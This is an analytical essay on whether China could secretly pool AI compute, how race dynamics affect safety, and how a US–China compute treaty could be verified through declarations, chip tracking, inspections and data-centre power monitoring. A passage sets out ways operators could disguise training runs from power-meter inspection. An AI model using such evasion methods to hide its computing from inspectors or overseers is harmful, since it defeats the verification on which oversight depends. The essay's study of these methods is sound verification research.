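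Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects other examples. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that China's rulers would come to see how much AGI matters, and he thought the survival of the free world depended on the outcome. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told President Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America "Must Win the AI War". In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

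Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, reportedly went further and claimed that a Chinese project already existed. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays a New Yorker report that in 2017 he told American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" while seeking billions of dollars in government money for OpenAI. According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, when officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." Intelligence agencies found no evidence of the project, and one official concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

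### Where the argument is weak

China has a limited amount of compute to pool. If Beijing took over every AI chip in the country, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, it would have only about a fifth more compute than one American site, Colossus 2. A more plausible project with a third of those chips would have about 40% as much as Colossus 2. Advocates of racing can fairly reply that a national project needs enough chips for one training run, not for a whole industry, and that American companies also divide their chips between research and customers. But such a project would leave Chinese companies very short of compute.

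The worry that pooling would go unnoticed is well founded for private clusters that the state redirects in place (case C), and partly for linked sites (case B). But hiding how chips are used doesn't add to their number, so an American planner who can't tell whether China is pooling compute can still put a rough upper limit on what a pooled project would have. That limit is less reassuring if Chinese researchers find a much more efficient way to train models, which would be harder to spot than a data centre.

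The argument also needs some estimate of how likely a hidden project is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance is 5%, and that slowing down would make the United States 40 percentage points more likely to lose to such a project. Slowing down then adds 2 percentage points to the overall chance of losing (5% of 40). If losing would be as bad as an AI disaster, racing is worthwhile only if the haste adds less than 2 points to the chance of a disaster. If a hidden project were 50% likely, the limit would be 20 points. A planner who just assumes the worst has in effect set the probability at 100% and would accept up to 40 points of extra risk. (This leaves out open competition from companies like DeepSeek, which may be a better reason to hurry.)

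Whether people think coming second would be disastrous depends on what they expect AI to do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from the usual economic advice to delay an irreversible investment that might fail badly. In its model, the fear of coming second removes the value of waiting, and players deploy early however large the shared catastrophe could be. A state that expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway won't expect its own restraint to prevent the catastrophe. Applied to the United States, this reasoning depends on whether China would deploy such a system, which is uncertain.

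If AI is more like electricity, the country that applies it best may gain more than the country that reaches some threshold first. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* calls this perhaps the most influential view in China. Some American officials also doubt that AGI is close. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". A worst-case planner would answer that even a small chance of a decisive Chinese lead justifies racing as insurance. That may be right, but racing has downsides, including a greater risk of accidents.

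One can accept all this without concluding that the United States should race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before others do. A government that races avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. The paper argues that this policy does not serve the national self-interest its supporters appeal to. The United States also has options between racing and stopping, such as spending more on watching China, protecting American models from theft, or slowing only the most dangerous work.

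A minority view is that developing AGI faster could make things safer. "Racing Toward Clarity", Sarah Kreps's paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), discusses how this could improve strategic stability. If the most dangerous period is the one in which neither side knows how close the other is, there is some case for shortening it. But a fast race could also leave each side less time to learn how close the other is.

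### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief, declaring in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that by then the US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

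American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. In August 1960, the first film returned by a Corona satellite covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier plane flights together. As more film came in, analysts searched the places where missiles could be and mostly didn't find any. In September 1961, a national intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers that could hit the United States at 10 to 25. Even that was too high, since the Soviet Union had 4 missiles and the United States had 40, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

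The United States had already responded to the supposed gap. In March 1961 Kennedy had asked Congress for more missile submarines and for twice the production capacity for Minuteman, a new land-based missile. The United States kept building after it found out that the Soviet lead didn't exist, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, 25 times as many as in 1961.

The buildup had other causes besides a bad estimate. The Air Force wanted more missiles than it got, members of Congress wanted contracts for their districts, and many officials liked being ahead. Satellite images also showed only what the Soviet Union had already built, so American officials still had to guess what it would build next. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Analysts of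 Chinese AI have a similar problem, since they can measure data centres much better than they can learn what Beijing intends to do with them.

The United States also raced to build the first atomic bomb against a rival that was not close to having one. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the German threat seriously, told Newsweek in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known Germany would fail. The Manhattan Project continued after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

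These cases give reason to distrust worst-case estimates, but American analysts have also underestimated other countries' progress, as they did with China's first nuclear test and Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991.

### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that better information can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. When µ is high, differences in capability affect the result more than skipping precautions does. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone. Winning safely is worth 1 to a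 team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

If two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1 each know only their own capability, a team with capability x chooses s = x/2. A team with capability 1.8 therefore chooses s = 0.9 and accepts a 10% risk of disaster.

Now suppose both teams' capabilities are public. The leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Any more caution would give the rival a reason to overtake it by being less careful. If the rival's capability is 0.5, the gap is 1.3 and the leader can be completely safe. If the rival's capability is 1.7, the gap is only 0.1, and the leader accepts a 90% risk of disaster.

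Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these risks for two teams:

| Hostility (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When skill matters a lot, a team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and it then wins only if its rival is weak too. If teams know each other's capabilities, even two strong teams take risks when they are closely matched. When skill matters less, weak teams are common, and learning how they compare with their rivals helps them.

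The column of zeros applies only when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', and an American developer knows a good deal about its own. So the model is not evidence that the United States would be safer if it stopped looking at China.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. Two states race, and each state's performance k is again its capability minus its safety level. The better performer has an advantage but doesn't always win:

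P(state 1 wins) = e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not hostility, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% at m = 2, which is hardly worth the danger. It rises to 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20.

For two equally capable states that know they are equal, the model implies a safety level of 2 / (m × hostility), again capped at 1. With hostility at 0.9, both states are completely safe at m = 2. Their safety falls to 0.37 at m = 6, a 63% chance of disaster, and to 0.22 at m = 10, a 78% chance.

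But the states may also learn that they are far apart, and then both can relax. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. With µ = 1.44 and hostility at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and riskier above that.

Nobody knows the value of m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will treat a race as decisive when they expect fast, fairly certain progress. People who think AGI will arrive suddenly and give its owner lasting dominance should therefore worry more about what happens when rivals learn they are close, while those who see AI as a general-purpose technology should expect openness to help.

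Both models assume that the teams' information is correct, which it was not in the case of the missile gap. They also leave out the possibility that rivals learn the truth and agree to slow down. The models help show why information could have opposite effects, but their percentages are not estimates of real risks.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy", which proposed a different way to avoid a race. Wang had paid for the "AI War" advertisement weeks earlier, but "Superintelligence Strategy" argued against an American Manhattan Project for AGI. According to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, it warned that an American bid for exclusive control of superhuman AI could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack.

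"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that this threat could keep the peace. If each country knows its rival would sabotage any bid for dominance, neither should attempt one. The paper compares this to nuclear deterrence and calls it mutual assured AI malfunction. Sabotage could begin with hidden cyberattacks and, in the extreme, escalate to strikes on data centres.

To make such a threat against China, the United States would have to know where a dangerous project was and what it was for. A new gigawatt campus (case A) would be easy to find, but it might belong to a company with ordinary customers. In case B, the saboteurs would have to find most of the linked sites, since newer training methods let a run continue when one site fails. In case C, they would attack a private company's cluster because of an order they had probably never seen.

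A mistaken attack would be serious. In the earlier example, an apparent leaked order raised the probability of pooling from 5% to just over 50%. A government that attacked on that evidence would have an almost 50% chance of attacking a country with no such project.

The threat might still work without good intelligence, because Beijing doesn't know how much Washington can see. Even a small chance of discovery could deter a project that would take years. It would do less to deter a single training run on private clusters, which might take about 100 days.

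China knows more about American data centres than the United States knows about Chinese ones, because American public records are much fuller. Sabotage might therefore restrain American developers more than Chinese ones.

According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, deterrence would probably not work even if both sides could see each other's projects clearly. The article argues that being first to AGI would bring such a large advantage that each side would want to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before the other could. On that view, seeing a rival's project clearly would give each side a reason to hurry.

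### Critics of the race account

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, calls the story of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". One of his co-authors wrote the Transformer article, which draws on their joint research. They argue that the story misdescribes what China is doing and could also become self-fulfilling. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) had already warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that a race, or even talk of one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

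Critics of the race account rely mainly on the Chinese government's stated goals. The State Council's AI+ policy of 2025 doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer, or the United States or competition, according to American Affairs. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the race account "powerful, yet misleading" because Chinese strategy prioritises long-term development. Transformer also reports that the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, a step Transformer considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI.

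They also point out that companies benefit from warnings about China. Companies have cited China when asking for government contracts, lighter regulation, and either stricter or looser export controls. This is a good reason to check the companies' claims, though a company can also profit from a warning that is true.

The usual reply is that evidence from a secretive state will always be thin, and that a secret project's absence from the AI+ policy means little because a public plan would not mention it. The Jamestown Foundation also disputes the critics' reading of the public documents, and describes the AGI race as a contest between political systems. American Affairs takes a position in between. It argues that Beijing hasn't settled on a single approach to AI, but notes that DeepSeek's success in January 2025 surprised many Americans who had underrated Chinese researchers.

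Thin evidence should make both sides less confident, and the lack of a visible project is not a sign of a hidden one. The critics seem to have the better case about what Beijing has decided so far, since the known policies mostly spread compute among many users. The critics can't rule out a short or fairly small secret effort, but a short, small effort is a weak justification for an American Manhattan Project.

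The claim that talk of a race helps cause one is harder to judge. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a 2026 collection of Cambridge essays that makes the same claim. Most of the evidence is anecdotal. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. This shows how the effect could work, but not that it has changed Chinese policy. The claim doesn't depend on whether China is racing now, so someone who suspects a hidden project has as much reason to worry about the effect as anyone else.

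### When better detection would help

Detection is most likely to calm a race when it shows that a feared rival is far behind or has no project, and when it happens before governments have committed their money. Credible evidence that China was not pooling its compute would probably make some American officials less inclined to race if it came from a source they trusted, but it wouldn't satisfy those who want to stay as far ahead as possible. The Soviet Union could have reassured the United States in 1958 by revealing how few missiles it had, but its leaders chose to boast instead.

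A rival known to be close can prompt a race. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American officials knew it had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority. After the launch he did, and the first American satellite followed within four months. South Africa, by contrast, had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and rivals who didn't know how far it had got didn't try to catch up.

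Something like the Sputnik reaction has already happened with Chinese AI. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said it showed that the race was very competitive and that President Trump had been right to cancel Biden's AI order. Trump cancelled the order the day R1 came out, so the model can't have been his reason, but it became an argument against restoring the rules.

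If American intelligence agencies found a pooled project in China, the effect on arguments for racing would depend on the project's size and progress as well as its existence. An accurate description of a project with 100,000 H100-equivalents might calm people who had imagined something much larger, while a headline about a secret Chinese AGI programme would probably alarm them.

Beijing's knowledge matters too, because it can already see roughly how much computing power American companies have. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model in which a wide gap between rivals lowers the risk when they are not very hostile but raises it when they are very hostile. *Safety Not Guaranteed* likewise finds that a moderately hostile laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If relations were bad enough, an American lead that reassures Washington could therefore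 encourage Beijing to take more risks.

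## What detectability means for international compute agreements

An agreement to limit AI computing is only as effective as its parties' ability to find undeclared computing. If the United States and China capped the size of their data centres and one of them left a large campus undeclared, the cap would restrain only the other country.

*How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement of such a cap into three jobs. Inspectors have to stop declared sites from breaking the rules, keep new chips from going to undeclared sites, and find the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. If they distrust a declared site, they can cut its power as a last resort. If they lose track of new chips, governments can halt production, because a handful of companies make the memory, packaging and lithography machines that the most advanced chips need. There is no comparable fallback for hidden chips,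 so the paper predicts that the search for them will fail first as limits get tighter.

### Proposed limits

Four of the eight proposals the paper compares give numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the MIRI treaty, whose 16-chip limit is the strictest. The others are Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and a 2025 proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table treats each H100 as performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and drawing 1.3 kilowatts.

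| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licence or monitoring for runs above | Ban on clusters above | Licence or monitoring for clusters above | Power of a cluster at the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None | 16 H100s | 21 kW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 130 kW |
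| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 1.3 MW |

Satellite searches are known to work for sites that draw about 10 MW or more. Aguirre's proposed limit of 100,000 H100s per cluster is well above that level, and Miotti's is just above it. All the lower proposed limits are far below it. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as three home car chargers, so satellites will not detect them.

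According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include no way to search for hidden sites. They rely on tracking chips from the factory, which does little about chips that were already hidden.

Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. Their ban would already cover some well-known models. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴.

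A treaty that limits computing speed also has to specify the numerical precision at which speed is measured. An H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so a limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would allow 10,000 H100s if measured at 16-bit precision but only 5,000 at 8-bit.

### How long a forbidden run takes

Inspectors have to catch a forbidden run before it ends, because the finished model fits on a few disks and its owner can copy it. The time a run takes is

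time = size of the run ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that a training run achieves. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

| Size of the run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
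| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Two visits a year, on dates the operator knew, would not stop a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 100,000 H100s, because the operator could start after one visit and finish about five months before the next. If the visits were unannounced, the chance of one falling within the run would still be only one in six. Weekly visits would fall within the run about four times, but they could easily miss a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the same cluster completes in seven hours. To enforce a limit that low, inspectors or their instruments have to stay at the site. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuous physical access at first.

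The IAEA has traditionally timed its checks in a similar way. It aims to detect missing nuclear material within a month if the material could go almost directly into a bomb, within three months if it is in spent fuel, and within a year if it would first need enrichment.

A small hidden site gives inspectors more time because it trains models more slowly. With 10,000 H100s, it would need ten months for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, so a satellite search of the whole country every three months would pass over it about three times. But if training becomes three times as efficient each year, the same site could produce an equally capable model in about three months next year and one month the year after. The parties to a treaty would have to speed up inspections every year or keep lowering the compute limit.

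### What access adds

National technical means are the ways a state can collect information without the other side's consent, such as satellites and signals interception. A treaty could add several kinds of access. The simplest is a declaration, in which each country lists its large data centres and what they run.

A treaty that required China to declare its AI data centers would change what an analyst has to prove. China is currently free to build a hall full of chips without announcing it, so finding one means little until somebody establishes its purpose. Under the treaty, failing to declare the hall would itself be a violation, whatever the chips were used for. This would help most with new campuses (case A) and with any linked sites (case B) missing from the declaration.

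Chip tracking keeps the list accurate as new chips arrive. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that Taiwan's TSMC does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips, that three firms make their high-bandwidth memory, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Those companies can't account for chips that Huawei has made in China, so inspectors would also have to work inside Chinese factories. If they did, nobody could add new chips to a hidden site, and its hardware would fall further behind each year.

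Challenge inspections let one side demand a short-notice visit to a site the other hasn't declared. Six of the eight proposals include them, including the survey of methods by Wasil and colleagues. They could settle a question like the one about the command complex near Beijing, but any government would resist letting foreigners into a military bunker. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no member requested one in its first 25 years.

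Inside a declared data centre, inspectors need to know what the chips are computing without learning company secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical:

- Security features built into the chips could keep a record of what each chip runs. Inspectors would have to trust the manufacturer, which is hard if the chip comes from Huawei and the inspector from Washington.
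- Network taps could copy the data passing between chips, and inspectors could compare it with the work the operator has declared. Both sides would have to examine the devices beforehand.
- Sensors outside the chips could measure power use and estimate how much computing took place. Inspectors would repeat samples of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust, and then check that the declared jobs add up to the estimated total.

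The other three are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. These need little new technology and could start soonest, whereas the technical methods still have unsolved problems. Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme.

The scheme covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it was not designed for Scher and colleagues' limits, which a far smaller cluster could break. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects workable ways to verify some rules but severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of AI in weapons. If a pooled project produced a military model, inspectors might be able to check its training but not how the army later used it.

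Interviews matter most when the state has redirected a private cluster (case C), because engineers may know who assigned a job. An engineer whose family needs permission to travel may not speak freely in Beijing. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis outside Iraq and to help their families leave with them. A similar right would conflict with China's travel curbs, so the Chinese government would probably resist it. Without it, interviews in China would be fairly weak evidence.

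### Watching the power meter

A power meter is one of the few instruments that inspectors could attach to an existing data centre without trusting its chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether power readings could reveal a training run at a site whose operator claims to run only inference.

The method relies on a regular cycle in the power use of large training runs. About once a second, the chips calculate together and draw a lot of power, then exchange their results and draw less. Inference has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive at random and the software keeps regrouping them. But the frequency of the cycle drifts in a real run as chips overheat or a slow machine holds up the rest, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it.

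Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. They cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measured how strongly each frequency stood out in each frame. A program then searches for the best path through the frames, with a penalty for sudden jumps in frequency:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L − λ × Σ |jump| ]

Here N is the number of frames, L is how far the chosen frequency stands out from the rest of its frame (on a logarithmic scale), and λ sets the penalty. A drifting beat forms a long, smooth path and scores high, unlike the random fluctuations of inference. The program reports training if V is above a threshold that only 1% of five-minute inference traces exceed.

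When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the program detected at least 96% of them, even with large drift. The detection rate of a standard fixed-frequency test fell from 98% with no drift to 23% with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Utility billing meters are far too slow for this, so inspectors would need their own.

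Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, most of which barely worked. The most effective varied the amount of work in each step at random, which hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows. A real run lasts much longer, so they combined the windows over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the whole day. The combined test caught 87% of the disguised runs. Most of the rest left so little trace that longer monitoring would not have helped.

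In a small experiment, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93%. At that rate, a month-long training run would take nearly two months, which would give other detection methods more time to find it.

The low false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. A 1% rate per window would produce about three false alarms per site every day. At a rate of 0.1% per site over the whole monitoring period, there would be about a 5% chance of a false alarm in at least one of the 52 large AI centres China counted in September 2026, assuming each site was independent and behaved like the simulation.

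That is a large assumption, because the study simulated all its power traces. The simulated training traces follow published measurements of real data centres, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference simulation themselves and haven't compared it with measured traces. They measured the overhead of evasion on a single chip and a very small model. An operator could also smooth out the beat by putting a battery between the chips and the meter, though inspectors could then move the meter between the battery and the chips.

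The power meter would help monitor sites where training is banned. If the treaty allowed some training, inspectors would still have to work out which run produced the beat in the readings and how large that run was. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) found that power readings alone give only a loose upper limit on how much hidden computing took place.

In case B, the beat should still appear at each site, since the chips in one building usually train in sync even when the sites rarely exchange data. In case C, the meter would probably only confirm training the company had already declared.

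### Why pooling is awkward for a treaty

Ten large sites are easier to inspect than a thousand small ones, so Scher and colleagues want countries to move their chips into a limited number of monitored facilities. But a government that gathers its chips in a few places for inspection has also done much of the work of pooling them. If it expelled the inspectors, it could start a very large training run immediately.

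A gigawatt campus filled with Huawei hardware could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in seven to nine days at 40% utilisation, and one of 10²⁷ in about 70 to 90 days. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, to give other governments time to respond. To get a year's warning of a 10²⁶ run, negotiators would have to stop either country from assembling more than about 8,000 H100s. A cluster of that size is below the detection floor, and the limit would rule out most commercial AI services.

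Scher and Thiergart's proposal to use slow links between groups of chips would be a partial remedy. A government that expelled the inspectors could replace the network equipment, but that would take time, and other countries would know why it was doing so.

Pooling also raises the question of what a treaty should limit. Most proposals limit the size of clusters or training runs, but a treaty could also restrict who directs a run. For example, it could forbid governments from taking over private clusters, or require them to declare every large run they commission.

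| What the treaty limits | Case A: new campus | Case B: linked sites | Case C: redirected clusters | What inspectors need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a cluster | A violation if the campus is over the limit | A violation only if linked sites count as one | No violation by the redirection itself | Declarations, chip records, satellite images |
| Size of a training run | A violation if the run is too large | The same, if inspectors add up the sites | The same, whoever gave the order | Instruments inside each large site |
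| Who directs the run | A violation | A violation | A violation | Contracts, job records, interviews |

Limits on clusters are the easiest to check, but they would miss case C. A limit on training runs applies no matter who is in charge, which makes it the best basis for a treaty meant to prevent dangerous models. It would not satisfy Americans who fear a national project as such, because if the state took over a large run that a Chinese company had permission to conduct, the run would stay the same size and still comply.

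Only a rule about state direction would cover case C, and it would be the hardest to check. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for defining a violation by purpose. It bans toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes, and it also requires that the types and amounts fit those purposes, which gives inspectors something to measure. The size of an AI training run does not indicate its purpose. State ownership also complicates the definition, since almost any large model that China Mobile trained could count as state-directed. The United States would also have to disclose what its defence and intelligence agencies ask American AI companies to do.

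A duty to declare state-commissioned runs seems more practical than a ban. Inspectors could rarely prove that a government had ordered a run, but a leaked contract or one honest interview would reveal a false declaration. The other party also wouldn't have to show that the model was dangerous.

### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, an unusually detailed scenario for an agreement between the United States and China. Unlike the forecast *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation. In the scenario, the two governments delay the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them into licensed data centres that both sides can audit. Companies continue to train models there, below a capability limit that the two countries raise together.

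In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes that the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to find 98.5% of all chips, mostly because the chips are in data centres too large to hide. Customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help trace the others. The plan assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5% and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The project calculates that this effort would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage, and the agreement should achieve its purpose before then. A reader on the project's blog quotes a passage in which the project puts the chance that a covert effort stays hidden and moves fast enough at less than 10%.

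Monitoring would be cheap by the industry's standards. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the initial equipment would cost under $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The 98.5% figure would be very hard to reach with what outsiders know now. The remaining 1.5% of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China in 2026 would be 27,000, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about three and a half months. But the estimate for smuggled Nvidia chips alone ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nvidia's customer records cover only the first buyer, and Huawei's are under Chinese control. The AI Futures Project assumes much better access than foreign analysts have today, but a government that expected an agreement would have months of negotiation to move chips and alter records.

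Whether hidden chips matter also depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, more than a gigawatt campus of Huawei hardware would hold. By 2029 the world has about 200 million, so the project has about 0.25% of the total and falls steadily behind. The same project would be far more dangerous under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, because everyone else would have stopped at 10²⁴ FLOP.

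A generous limit therefore makes hidden chips less valuable, but it leaves more chips in the open for a government to seize. The researcher Tom Davidson calls these chips "dry tinder", according to *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. If the agreement collapsed, governments could quickly redirect a huge amount of monitored computing to the research the agreement had held back. The scenario partly addresses this by putting each country's newest computers on territory the other can reach, so that breaking the agreement would put them at risk. That might work, but few governments would want their best computers within a rival's reach.

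The reader who quoted the figure of less than 10% objects that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would gain from signing and cheating even if its covert project never succeeded. The objection has some force, because the country that is behind benefits more from a pause. But under the plan China's declared data centres would face the same limit, and if other countries discovered the cheating, China could lose the agreement restraining the United States.

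Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the main difficulty is political rather than one of verification. The two governments would have to settle who keeps the technological lead, who gets access to frontier research and who inspects sites linked to the military. Plan A makes the agreement attractive to China by giving its companies time to catch up and access to algorithms, terms Friedman expects Washington to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. This seems the strongest of the objections, because better inspection methods wouldn't resolve it.

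The AI Futures Project is less sure about covert projects than the precise figures suggest. Its members had different intuitions while writing, and they say more work could improve the analysis considerably.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. The channel could help if one side noticed something alarming, such as an unexplained campus, and wanted to ask about it before reacting. But it doesn't oblige either government to answer truthfully, and it gives inspectors no access to data centres.

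The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the US government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures and develop joint guidelines for managing the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities.

Unofficial talks have a longer history. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks since October 2019 and published three research reports on AI terminology. Shared definitions would matter in a treaty, because a country that counted linked data centres separately could run case B and still claim to be within a limit on cluster size.

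Alexander expects the monitoring technology in Plan A to take one to two years of work, so if the two governments had started in December 2026, they would not have had it before the end of 2027.
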